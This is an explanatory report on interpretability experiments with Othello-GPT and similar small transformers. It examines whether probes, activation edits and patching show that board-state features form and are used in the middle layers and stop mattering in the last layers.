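# Mid-network semantic features in transformers trained on synthetic tasks

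## What is the claim, and how is it tested?

Mid-network semantic features are properties of a task's hidden state that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, represents in its middle layers. The word "semantic" distinguishes them from properties of the input symbols. For example, if the input is a list of moves in a board game, who owns a given square after those moves is a semantic feature, because the list does not state it and it can only be worked out by applying the rules to the moves. Researchers often study such features in small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. The data for these tasks come from known rules, so the researchers know the correct hidden state at every step.

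In the best-known experiment, from *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A simple classifier could read the state of the board from the later layers almost without error. Altering that state in the middle layers shifted the predicted moves towards those legal on the altered board, but altering it in the last two layers had no effect.

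Hazineh and colleagues' explanation has three parts, which this report calls formation, use and late inertness. The feature forms by the middle layers, the model uses it there to compute its prediction, and after that changing the feature has almost no effect on the output, although a classifier can still read it. They offer this account as a hypothesis when they discuss their measurements, but their conclusion presents formation and use as demonstrated. The difference matters because the three parts rest on different evidence. Formation is tested by checking what a classifier can read at each depth, while use and late inertness are tested by changing the feature and observing what happens. Late inertness is also a negative finding, which can mean either that the feature has stopped mattering or that the test was a poor one.

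Papers on this subject often call such features "emergent", meaning that they are hard to read near the input of a trained model but easy to read some layers later in the same forward pass. The term does not refer to when the features arose during training.

### Blocks, the residual stream and the unembedding

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary (pieces of words in a language model, moves in a game model), and returns a score for every possible next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of N blocks, also called layers. "Layer n of N" means the output of the n-th block, counting from 1.

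Each block has two components. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms each position by itself. Neither component overwrites the vector that it receives. Both add to it, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream, the view of the architecture that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, adopt throughout. With z for the vector at one position, A for the attention output and M for the MLP output,

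zₙ = zₙ₋₁ + Aₙ + Mₙ.

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a weighted sum Σⱼ aⱼVzⱼ over the current position and all earlier ones, where zⱼ is the stream at position j after the previous block and V is a learned matrix. The weights aⱼ sum to one and depend on how well position j matches the current position. In models that predict the next token, a mask prevents every head from using later positions.

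After the last block, the unembedding matrix U turns the final vector z_N into one score, or logit, per token: logits = Uz_N. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. These formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at several points in real models.

Each block only adds to the stream, so a change at layer n affects the output in two ways. It stays in the sum and reaches the unembedding directly, and it also alters what the later blocks compute. A later change leaves fewer blocks for it to affect, and a change after the last block passes only through the unembedding. When somebody changes the vector at one position, the later blocks can still use attention to retrieve unchanged information from all the earlier positions.

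### Why a synthetic task, and why Othello

In a game, a few lines of code compute the board after any list of moves, so correct labels for a classifier are easy to produce. In ordinary text, nobody can say for certain what state a model ought to be tracking. Games are even more useful when experimenters edit a model's activations to test whether a feature matters. If an experimenter turns a square from white to black inside the model, the rules fix which moves should now be legal, so the experimenter can check whether the new output is right. In ordinary language, an experimenter can often say only that the output changed. The rules also fix the legal moves on boards that no legal game could reach. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of edits on 1,000 reachable positions and on 1,000 unreachable ones, which lie outside anything in the training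 data. However, we may learn little about a model of language from a model of one board game.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs. A move is legal only if it flanks, meaning that the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose one or more opposing discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line. The enclosed discs then change colour. If four squares in a row hold black, white, white and nothing, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. If the white disc next to the empty square had been black, the move would not be legal along that row. So the colour of one disc can decide whether a move is legal, and that colour can change long after the disc was placed. The board is therefore a hidden state, because someone who knows only which player placed each disc does not know who owns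 it now.

Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT, a transformer, for this game. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so predicting the next move does not require strategy. The model is not given the board, the rules or any information about which squares are adjacent.

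The model's top-ranked move is illegal 0.01 per cent of the time on games outside the training set, compared with 93.29 per cent for the same network before training. Memorising games cannot account for this. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. A second version, trained on about 112,000 championship games, chose illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time. The experiments that follow mostly use the version trained on random games, or close copies of it.

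*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises the usual account of the model's computation, in which the model first updates a representation of the board and then derives the legal moves from it. Formation and use correspond to these two steps, with the added claim that each happens at particular depths in the network.

Whether the model appears to store the board linearly depends on how the squares are labelled. Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty, and concluded that the model stores the board in a non-linear form. Hazineh and colleagues instead labelled each square mine, yours or empty, relative to the player about to move, as did Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. With these labels, a linear classifier recovers the board from the model's activations almost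 perfectly.

A little algebra explains the gap. Let s be +1 if the player to move owns the disc and −1 if the opponent does, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when the product st is +1. No weighted sum of s and t gives their product, so a linear classifier that reads ownership perfectly can still fail on colour. The relative labels also suit the task, since the same network predicts moves for both players and the flanking rule refers only to one's own discs and the opponent's. (Li and colleagues have black move first and the appendix of Hazineh and colleagues has white. With relative labels it makes no difference.)

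### Reading the feature: probes

A linear probe is a classifier that takes the activations at one layer and predicts the feature:

p = softmax(Wz).

The probe for one square of the Othello board is a matrix W with three rows of 512 numbers, one row each for mine, yours and empty. The experimenter freezes the transformer, fits W on positions where the true board is known, and measures accuracy on games not used in the fit. Fitting a separate probe for each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, which is the evidence for the formation of these features.

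A feature is decodable if a probe can read it with high accuracy. This shows that the information is present at that layer in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that anything in the model extracts it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place claims about the inside of models on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, the next is intervention, and the highest is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one, so even probe accuracy close to 100 per cent supports only a claim of association.

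The probe may not be reading the feature it was fitted to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that succeeds by detecting word frequency. Two controls guard against misreading a high score.

One test is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network, since random weights still pass on a good deal of information about the input. Li and colleagues found that a linear probe classifying each square as black, white or empty made errors on 27 to 29 per cent of squares in an untrained network and 20 to 23 per cent in the trained one, so training had added little that such a probe could find. With a one-hidden-layer probe, the error rate was about 26 per cent in the untrained network and 1.7 per cent at layer 7 of the trained one.

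These baselines need checking too. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34 to 37 per cent for their probe on a random network. Always answering "empty" would do better, since about half of all squares are empty over the course of a game. The low figure probably reflects how they fitted or applied the probe more than the information in a random network.

The other control measures how accurately the labels can be predicted from the input alone, without the computation in question. Garg (2026) did this for Othello-GPT in *How High Is 0.6?*, giving a classifier a summary of the moves that records who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but does not simulate flips. The classifier labelled 80 per cent of squares correctly as black, white or empty, where chance is 46 per cent. A linear probe on the model's activations reached 74 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the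 model tracks flips. When the labels were mine, yours or empty, the classifier scored 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent.

Garg proposes to report such scores as a share of what was left to gain:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the simple summary's accuracy, 0.81, and the ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board. By this measure, the relative probe recovers 92 per cent of what the flips add. The correction is largest for middling scores. A probe that reads the relative board with 90 per cent accuracy has recovered slightly less than half of the distance from floor to ceiling. The correction therefore affects claims about formation, which depend on the layer at which one declares the board complete.

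### Changing the feature: edits

To find out whether the model uses a feature, one has to change it and watch the output. The simplest edit adds a vector to the residual stream during the forward pass:

z′ = z + αv.

Here v is a direction in the 512-dimensional space and α sets how far to push along it. Nanda and colleagues take v from the probe. To make a square "mine", they push along the direction the probe associates with "mine" for that square.

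The other two groups use the probe less directly. Li and colleagues start from z and take repeated small steps, z′ = z − α∂L/∂z, where L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board. Hazineh and colleagues choose the desired probe output s′ and learn an approximate inverse of the probe to find a vector z′ that satisfies Wz′ = s′, where W now covers all 64 squares. Because W maps 512 numbers onto 192, many vectors satisfy this equation, and they may affect the next block differently even though they all give the same probe output.

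An experimenter also has to decide where to edit. A single-layer edit changes the stream at one layer, while an all-layer edit repeats the change at every layer, or at every layer from some starting point to the end. Li and colleagues repeated the edit because, after a single edit, later blocks still use older information about the board that the edit did not change. This is sensible for steering the model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which attempts to define when a network has a "world model", makes the same distinction in general terms: a single layer is a useful unit for reading such a model, while controlling it may take edits at several. But when a repeated edit works, we cannot tell which of the layers mattered. Only single-layer edits can test use and late inertness, and even their effects are not confined to one layer, since the added vector stays in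 the stream from that layer onwards.

To score an edit in Othello, Li and colleagues count the N legal moves on the edited board, take the model's N highest-ranked moves, and add up the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Scoring the unedited model against the edited board in the same way shows how many errors there would be if the edit did nothing.

A successful edit is an intervention, so it shows that changing the activations in this way, at this layer, changes the output on the inputs tested. It does not show that the model has no other route to the answer. The effect may also come from the size of the change rather than its direction, since a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a network. A control for this is to make a change of equal size in a random direction. If that alters the predictions just as much, the effect can't be attributed to the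 feature.

Two studies of other models show why such controls are needed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a true/false probe for a language model into many smaller features and switches off selected groups of them, with a random group for comparison. The features that best match the probe's direction are not reliably the ones that drive the model's answers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models with informative probes. In Chameleon-7B, an edit along a single direction has a clear effect. In BAGEL, the effect of such an edit is indistinguishable from chance, and a broader edit across sixteen dimensions also does no better than its controls. So even in models much larger than Othello-GPT, a probe can decode information along a direction that does not steer the model.

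When editing a feature has no effect, it is best to show that another edit of similar size works at the same layer before calling the feature inert. A random direction that also has no effect is not a useful control here, because both edits may have been too weak or made where no edit of that kind could work.

### Borrowing activations: patching

Activation patching avoids choosing a direction by hand. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, a source and a target, and replaces the target's vector at one layer and position with the source's:

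z′ = z̃,

where z̃ comes from the source run. The rest of the target run then continues from z′. If the output moves towards the source's output, the replaced vector carried something that the model uses. A narrower version swaps only the part that lies along one direction u of length 1, and leaves everything else in place:

z′ = z + ((z̃ − z)·u)u.

Patching is attractive because z̃ is a vector that the model itself produces. Setting activations to zero or adding noise can push a network into states that never arise in normal operation, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that this can undermine the conclusions.

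The weakness of full patching is that it transfers every feature at once. Swapping the whole vector at the last position of layer N of N reproduces the source's prediction exactly, because the unembedding has no other input. That result is guaranteed, so it is not evidence about any particular feature. Patching therefore needs pairs of inputs that differ in the feature of interest and little else. Such pairs are hard to find in Othello because every legal move fills one square and flips at least one other. A useful control is to patch from a source with the same value of the feature, which should leave the prediction unchanged. For the narrow version of patching, a random u serves as the control, as it does for vector addition.

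Ferrando and colleagues also warn that after any kind of edit, later components sometimes compensate for the change. This effect, known as self-repair, can make a component look unimportant even though the model normally relies on it.

### Reading the answer early: the logit lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer:

logitsₙ = Uzₙ.

The logit lens gives the prediction that the model would make if it skipped all the remaining blocks. It shows predicted moves, whereas a probe decodes the board state, and it needs no fitting. It also helps show how early the model computes its answer. If legal moves already score clearly higher than illegal ones at layer n, the model must have done some of the work of turning the board into moves by that layer.

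When Nanda and colleagues applied the lens to Othello-GPT, the share of cases in which the top-ranked move was illegal fell steadily from 21.5 per cent after layer 1 to 0.1 per cent after layer 8. As a control, they applied the same unembedding to a randomly initialised network, where the figure was 85.6 per cent. The steady fall counts against the view that the model uses the board state to determine its move at a single layer.

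A poor result from the lens is harder to interpret than a good one, because training fits U only to the output of the last block, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. In some language models, the lens gives implausible predictions at intermediate layers for this reason, so researchers fit a small transformation for each layer before applying U. A good result shows that a move is already favoured at that layer. But because the lens, like a probe, only reads activations without changing them, it can't show how the model arrived at the move or whether later blocks rely on it.

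### Decodable is not the same as used

Whether a probe can read a feature and whether changing the feature alters the prediction are separate questions, so four combinations are possible. The invented examples in the table use a transformer that receives a person's steps along a corridor, each either "left" or "right", and predicts which steps are possible next.

| | Changing it alters the prediction | Changing it does nothing |
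|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | A probe reads the walker's position, and moving the stored position to the right-hand wall removes "right" from the predictions. | A probe reads how many steps the walker has taken, and altering that count leaves the predictions as they were. |
| **Not decodable** | A linear probe fails on the position, which the model stores in a tangled code, yet patching in the vector from a walk that ended at the wall removes "right". | No probe finds the colour of the walls, which the input never mentions, and pushing along a direction fitted to it has no effect. |

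The claim about Othello-GPT is that the model's representation of the board can be decoded in both the middle layers and the last two, but changing it alters the prediction only in the middle layers.

"Not decodable" always means not decodable by a given probe for a given set of labels. Othello-GPT seemed to belong at the bottom left when researchers used linear probes with the labels "black" and "white", because those probes did poorly while edits based on a more flexible probe worked. Linear probes succeeded with the labels "mine" and "yours", which moved the same model to the top left.

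A real model can show several of these combinations at once. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in synthetic images, and it learned to do so without error. Such a model processes an image as a grid of patches plus one extra token, the CLS token, which it uses to produce its answer. Huang and Chang patched activations between images with different counts and fitted linear probes for the count at each depth.

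In the middle layers, probes could read the count only weakly from the patches that contained objects, yet moving one of these patches from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from object patches with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but patching them had no effect. Probes on the CLS token passed 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

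Huang and Chang suggest that attention moves the count from the object patches into the CLS token in the middle layers and no longer draws on the patches after that. They call this interpretation preliminary, and it rests on one model and 20 pairs of images. The patches from which the count is only weakly decodable may still carry something related to it that a probe for the exact number misses, and patching would transfer this too because it moved whole vectors. In images with three or four objects, patching often failed to restore the full count, which is consistent with this explanation.

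The information in the counting model's late object patches, like the board state in the last layers of Othello-GPT, is easy to decode, but editing it doesn't change the output. The counting model takes its answer from the CLS token alone, so changes to the object patches can't affect the output once later layers no longer attend to them. This explanation doesn't apply to Othello-GPT, where the edit changes the vector at the last position of the sequence, which the model uses to compute the next move.

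## What did the layer-by-layer edits of Othello-GPT show?

Hazineh and colleagues trained their own copy of Othello-GPT on the random games that Li and colleagues had released, then fitted one linear probe per layer. They trained each probe on more than a million games with 59 positions each, according to *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, an earlier and longer report on the same experiments by Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang.

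### Where a probe can read the board

The researchers fitted the probes once with each set of labels. The third column below is calculated as 64 times the error rate with the relative labels.

| Layer | Accuracy: mine, yours or empty | Squares misread per board | Accuracy: black, white or empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 5.9 | 75.7% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 3.3 | 75.8% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 1.9 | 75.7% |
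| 4 | 98.3% | 1.1 | 75.7% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 0.6 | 75.6% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 75.4% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 74.9% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 74.9% |

With the relative labels, accuracy climbs quickly over the first four layers and stops improving after layer 6, where the probe misreads about one square in every three boards. With black and white as labels, accuracy stays near 75 per cent at every layer, only slightly better than a probe with no information about colour could achieve. After t moves, 4 + t squares hold discs, so over the 59 positions of a game an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty. A probe that perfectly separated empty from occupied squares and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on 30/64 + ½ × 34/64 of the squares, or 73 per cent.

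*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how a single neuron led Nanda to the relative labels. On odd moves, this neuron in the sixth block (layer 5, counting from 0) seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2. On even moves, it responded to the same squares with the colours swapped. In both cases, the opponent has the disc on D1 and the player to move has the disc on E2. Nanda then trained separate black-and-white probes on odd and even moves. Each was nearly perfect, but their directions for a given square were almost opposite, so no single black-versus-white direction works for both odd and even moves.

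### What the list of moves already gives away

An accuracy of 99.5 per cent includes many squares that anyone could label without simulating the game. Garg measured how many on 1,000 random games by training classifiers on three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves. A classifier given only the move number and the square's location labelled 62 per cent of squares correctly as mine, yours or empty. Adding information about the last few moves raised this to 66 per cent. Adding which player had placed a disc on the square, and how long ago, raised it to 81 per cent, which is the baseline for the linear probe's 99 per cent in the first section.

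Most of that baseline accuracy comes from empty squares, which the list of moves shows directly. On occupied squares, the best summary was right 65 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Garg also tested whether adding the activations to the summary improves a linear probe's accuracy. Adding them at layer 6 raised accuracy from 81 to 99 per cent when the probe classified squares as mine, yours or empty. Adding them at layer 5 made no difference when it classified squares as black, white or empty.

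Measured against the same floor, the accuracies that Hazineh and colleagues report for each layer imply that a linear probe at layer 1 recovers 52 per cent of what the flips add. The share rises to 73 per cent at layer 2, 85 at layer 3, 91 at layer 4 and 97 from layer 6 onwards. These shares are rough, since the floor and the probes come from different samples of games and different copies of the network. The floor could also be higher, because, as Garg points out, a summary with some rule of thumb for guessing flips would raise it. That would lower the share at layer 1 more than at layer 6. Still, the board seems to form gradually. A good part of it is there after one block, and each later block adds less than the one before, so there is no obvious layer at which to call the board finished.

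### How the edit works

To find out which layers matter for the prediction, Hazineh and colleagues tried to make the network treat one game as if it were another. They took a game in progress and two legal next moves, A and B, and ran the model on the game with each move added. This gave two vectors of logits for the following move, ℓ_A and ℓ_B. They then ran the game with B again, stopped at one layer, and used that layer's probe to read the board from z, the vector at the last position. They replaced z with a new vector z′, from which the probe reads the board that A would have produced. They then ran the remaining blocks as usual to get a third vector of logits, ℓ′.

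If the model computes its prediction from the board, ℓ′ should look like ℓ_A although the model's input still contains B. Their measure of likeness is cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x||y|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Since the two games differ by only one move, ℓ_B resembles ℓ_A to some extent before anyone edits anything. The effect of the edit is therefore a difference:

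cos(ℓ′, ℓ_A) − cos(ℓ_B, ℓ_A).

They computed this for every layer and for games of different lengths, and averaged over 50 games.

The boards after A and B always differ in at least two squares, because each fills a square that the other leaves empty. Usually some discs also have different owners. This edit therefore changes both which squares are empty and who owns the discs, so changed ownership alone may not explain a success.

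The write-ups describe the search for z′ in slightly different ways. According to Chiu and colleagues, gradient descent solves a fresh problem for each edit,

z′ = argmin L(Wz*, s′),

where the minimum is over candidate vectors z*, s′ is the desired board and L measures how far the probe's output is from it. The later paper describes using gradient descent to find an inverse map from boards to activations. The difference may matter. At least 320 of the stream's 512 dimensions have no influence on what the probe reads. If the search starts from the original z, plain gradient descent leaves those dimensions alone, because the gradient lies entirely within the directions that the probe uses. An inverse map computes z′ from the board only, and anything else that z contained is lost.

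### Where the edit worked

Before comparing layers, Hazineh and colleagues give a simpler demonstration at layer 6, called a latent saliency map. They choose one possible move, change the owner of each disc on the board in turn, and record how much each change raises or lowers the move's logit. Changes that would make an illegal move legal raise its logit, and changes that would make a legal move illegal lower it. Because this edit leaves the empty squares empty, it is better evidence about ownership than the comparison of A with B. But it is a visual check on a few positions (one in the paper and three in the earlier report), and they call it qualitative. They also chose the layer after seeing results, since Chiu and colleagues had noticed that the quality of the maps differed across layers 5 to 8 even though the probes were about equally accurate there.

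In the comparison of A with B, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had almost no effect in the last two layers. Chiu and colleagues report that late edits "produced very little changes to the next-move logits", while the later paper reports that these edits seem not to affect the decision at all. Both describe this as surprising because the probes perform well in the same layers.

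The logits hardly changed when the vector was edited after layer 8, where only the unembedding remains. If the edit had erased everything in the vector except the board, it should have ruined the prediction. The stable logits suggest that the edit left most of the vector unchanged and altered only a part that the unembedding largely ignores.

The most useful comparison is between layers 6 and 7, because probe accuracy is 99.5 per cent at both. An edit at layer 6 can act through blocks 7 and 8 before the unembedding, while an edit at layer 7 can act only through block 8. If the first changes the predicted moves and the second does not, then block 7 is the last block that makes much use of the board in the form that the probe reads. This is more specific than the paper's summary, which places the use of the board about halfway through the model. However, the inference combines the saliency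 map at layer 6 with the failure at layer 7, and these come from two different kinds of edit.

The authors have offered two explanations for why the edit works less well later in the game. In the paper they suggest that the network might rely on "surface statistics" late in the game, when the tree of possible continuations has shrunk. In the earlier report Chiu and colleagues suspected that the measure was responsible, because the number of legal moves changes over a game and cosine similarity may behave differently for vectors with many high entries than for vectors with few. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The first is somewhat plausible, since guessing any empty square works better when few are left, but so many different histories can lead to a late position that the network can't have memorised them. Until someone repeats the test with a measure based on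 move legality, the effect of game length is weak evidence about how the network works.

### Is the board finished by layer 5?

To explain the late failure, Hazineh and colleagues sort the attention heads by where they attend. "Mine" heads attend to earlier moves by the player about to move, and "theirs" heads to moves by the opponent. Since the players alternate, both types attend to roughly every second position. "Last" heads attend only to one of the two most recent moves, and "first" heads only to the opening move. The table gives each type's share in per cent. Each layer has eight heads, so one that always behaves the same way counts for 12.5 per cent.

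| Layer | Mine | Theirs | Last | First | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 0 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 24.2 |

The authors argue that all heads in layers 1 to 4 are "mine" or "theirs" heads, and that "last" heads first appear in layer 5. They conclude that the board is largely complete from layer 5 onwards, and that this is why edits fail in deeper layers. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the network may move the completed board to the final positions of the sequence, where the "last" heads read it. They were unsure what the "first" heads do, and mention that attending to the first token may just be what inactive heads do.

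These counts support the argument only loosely. More than a third of the heads in layer 1 and a quarter in layer 2 are neither of the two types that supposedly make up the early layers. The large change also comes later than layer 5, as "mine" and "theirs" heads make up 87 per cent of layers 5 and 6 but only 22 per cent of layer 7. Layer 7 is therefore a closer match than layer 5 for the point where the edits stop working. The heads are also classified by where they attend, not by what information they carry. A "mine" head attends to squares where the current player once placed a disc, which is the information behind Garg's floor of 81 per cent. Information about which discs were later flipped must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the MLPs, which the counts leave out.

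The argument from the heads also doesn't show that later blocks stop using the board. Even if the board is complete at layer 5, later blocks could still read it, so an edit could still change the prediction. The successful edit at layer 6 shows that this happens at least once.

Hazineh and colleagues list "Board State Information Finalized in Middle Layers" among the conclusions on their poster, but in the paper's discussion they offer it only as a hypothesis. They measured probe accuracy at each layer, the similarity of logits after an edit, and which positions the heads attend to.

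### Smaller models

Hazineh and colleagues trained a series of models with one to eight layers and either one or eight heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9 per cent of the time on 500 games outside the training set, and the best model reached 99.9 per cent. They found that a probe at a given layer was about equally accurate whatever the size of the model. For example, probe accuracy after the first layer was similar in models with one, four and eight layers.

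In the one-layer model, the probe could read much of the board, but edits failed. The paper concludes that this model does not use its board representation to choose a move. Chiu and colleagues were more careful in the earlier report, where they attributed the failure to the lack of a later layer that could turn an edited board into different moves. They nevertheless took the model's 95 per cent rate of legal moves as a sign that a network can play mostly legal moves without relying on a board. That may be true, but the failed edits do not establish it.

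The model with four layers and one head behaved like the full eight-layer model. Edits had the most effect about halfway through and changed very little in the last two layers, 3 and 4. This fits poorly with the idea that late edits fail because the model has already finished computing the board. In the eight-layer model, the probe at layer 4 is right on 98.3 per cent of squares, and edits there work. If probe accuracy at a given layer is similar across models, the four-layer model's board should be about as complete at layer 4, yet edits there fail. They also fail at layer 3, where its board is probably still improving.

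Edits at the same depth, with a similarly complete board, therefore give opposite results depending on how many blocks follow. Where edits stop working seems to depend more on the distance to the output than on the state of the board. The paper shows the accuracies and similarities for the smaller models only as plots, so this comparison relies on its descriptions of them. The comparison would be worth repeating with exact figures, because the eight-layer model alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

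### How much weight can the experiment bear?

Hazineh and colleagues presented the paper at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop and described it as ongoing work. The main result for each model size is an average over 50 games, shown as a coloured grid of layers and game lengths. The text gives no figures for the size of the effect or its variation between games.

Cosine similarity is also an indirect measure of whether the predicted moves are legal on the new board. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can greatly change the cosine. For example, with a vocabulary of two moves, the logits (2, −2) and (−2, 2) favour opposite moves and have a cosine of −1. Adding 10 to each entry gives (12, 8) and (8, 12), which produce the same probabilities as before but have a cosine of 0.92. The similarity after an edit may therefore be high even when the predicted moves are wrong,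 and a small difference in similarity between layers is hard to translate into a difference in legality.

The paper describes no control edit in a random direction. This is a modest problem for the middle layers, because a random edit seems unlikely to make ℓ′ more like the logits of one particular alternative game, or to reproduce the pattern in the saliency map. The late layers lack a more important control, an edit of similar size that does change the prediction there. Without one, the failure at layers 7 and 8 remains ambiguous. Other researchers' all-layer edits don't resolve this because they don't isolate those layers.

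The small number of games is less worrying for the middle layers, because a separate experiment with many more edits had similar results. Baldwin (2024, *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*) trained another eight-layer model on 5 million random games and tested about 28,000 edits. For each edit, Baldwin took the board from a different game, passed it through the pseudo-inverse of a layer's probe (a standard substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none), and replaced the whole vector at that layer with the result. Baldwin then measured the probability the model gave to moves that were illegal on the new board. This probability was lowest for edits at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6.

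Baldwin's late edits did worse because overwriting the vector leaves only the new board and removes any work the model has already done towards choosing its moves. At a late layer, that work includes part of the answer, so a poor result there is weak evidence about whether the network still uses the board. This problem may not affect the other experiment. Early edits failed because later blocks mostly restored the true position from the rest of the sequence.

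In a smaller edit, Baldwin changed the corner disc on A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves in that position. But the probe's directions for A1 and the neighbouring square B2 overlap, so the edit also turned B2 black in the model's representation, and the model gave too little probability to a legal move on B4. Hazineh and colleagues' method specifies the desired state of all 64 squares at once, which guards against such side effects when the probe can detect them.

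Baldwin also applied the layer-6 probe, without refitting it, to the activations at other layers. On the early layers it did about as well as the probes fitted there. At layers 7 and 8 its accuracy clearly fell, while probes fitted to those layers stayed above 97 per cent. The board can therefore still be read at the end of the network, but along somewhat different directions than at layer 6.

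## Do other experiments on Othello-GPT agree?

Other groups have mostly edited several layers of Othello-GPT in the same run, and they measured success by counting illegal moves, a more direct measure than the cosine similarity that Hazineh and colleagues used. Their results confirm that the model uses its representation of the board to predict moves. The results also give some support to the finding that late edits fail, but they make it less likely that the model finishes computing the board before it starts to use it.

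### Starting the edit at different layers

The probe that Li and colleagues used for their edits had one hidden layer and labelled squares black, white or empty. Its error rate fell from 11.3 per cent at layer 1 to 3.4 per cent at layer 4 and 1.7 per cent at layer 7, then rose to 4.6 per cent at layer 8. The linear probe for mine, yours or empty shows no such rise. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probe computes colour from two simpler features, who owns the disc and which player is to move. If so, the rise at layer 8 may only mean that the player to move is harder to read there. The exact figures also seem to depend on how one fits the probe, since Garg reached only 89 per cent accuracy with a non-linear probe fitted on a sample of 1,000 games.

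For each edit, Li and colleagues chose one square, a new state for it and a starting layer. At the starting layer they adjusted the vector at the last position until the probe read the new state. They then ran the next block, adjusted its output in the same way, and continued like this up to and including layer 8. The best starting layer was layer 4, so the best version of the edit changed five layers. It reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. (An appendix names layer 5 as the best starting layer.)

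Starting the edits at an earlier or later layer worked less well. Li and colleagues suggest that the first few layers don't yet hold a reliable representation of the board, so editing them does damage. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe read the new board, but the model's predictions did not match it. Their explanation is that too little computation remains at that depth for the model to work out the new moves.

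This result, from a different probe, a better measure and far more test cases, agrees with what Hazineh and colleagues found in the last two layers. But the two groups explain the failure differently. Hazineh and colleagues propose that the model has already finished computing the board and used it, so the last blocks no longer use it. The other explanation is that too little computation remains, in which case the last blocks might still read the board but be unable to turn it into a new set of moves. The starting-layer experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A later start also means fewer edited layers, so an edit that starts late could fail because of its depth or because it is repeated too few times.

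Li and colleagues repeated the edit because the model could undo a single one. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, but after the next block the probe read the disc's original colour again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the model eventually stopped changing the disc back.

### Adding a vector at every layer

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with vector addition along the linear probe's direction for the chosen square at every layer. This worked about as well as the more complicated method, which made 0.12 errors on the same test when flipping a disc and 0.11 when erasing one.

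| Edit | Layers edited | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change one square, reachable boards | 4 to 8 | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change one square, unreachable boards | 4 to 8 | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: flip one disc | all | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase one disc | all | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: undo a flip made by the last move | all | 1.69 | 0.49 |
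| Nanda and colleagues: flip one disc after move 30 | all | 1.99 | 0.11 |

A second semantic feature is which discs the last move flipped. A linear probe can detect these flips and does so best at layer 6. To undo a flip, Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, which moved the predictions most of the way towards those for a board where the disc had not changed colour.

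Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg recently replicated this result in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026). They edited the last position at every layer and got close to zero errors, even when they changed several squares at once. However, they tried a range of edit strengths for each test case. If they kept the best one each time, their error counts are lower than a fixed strength would give.

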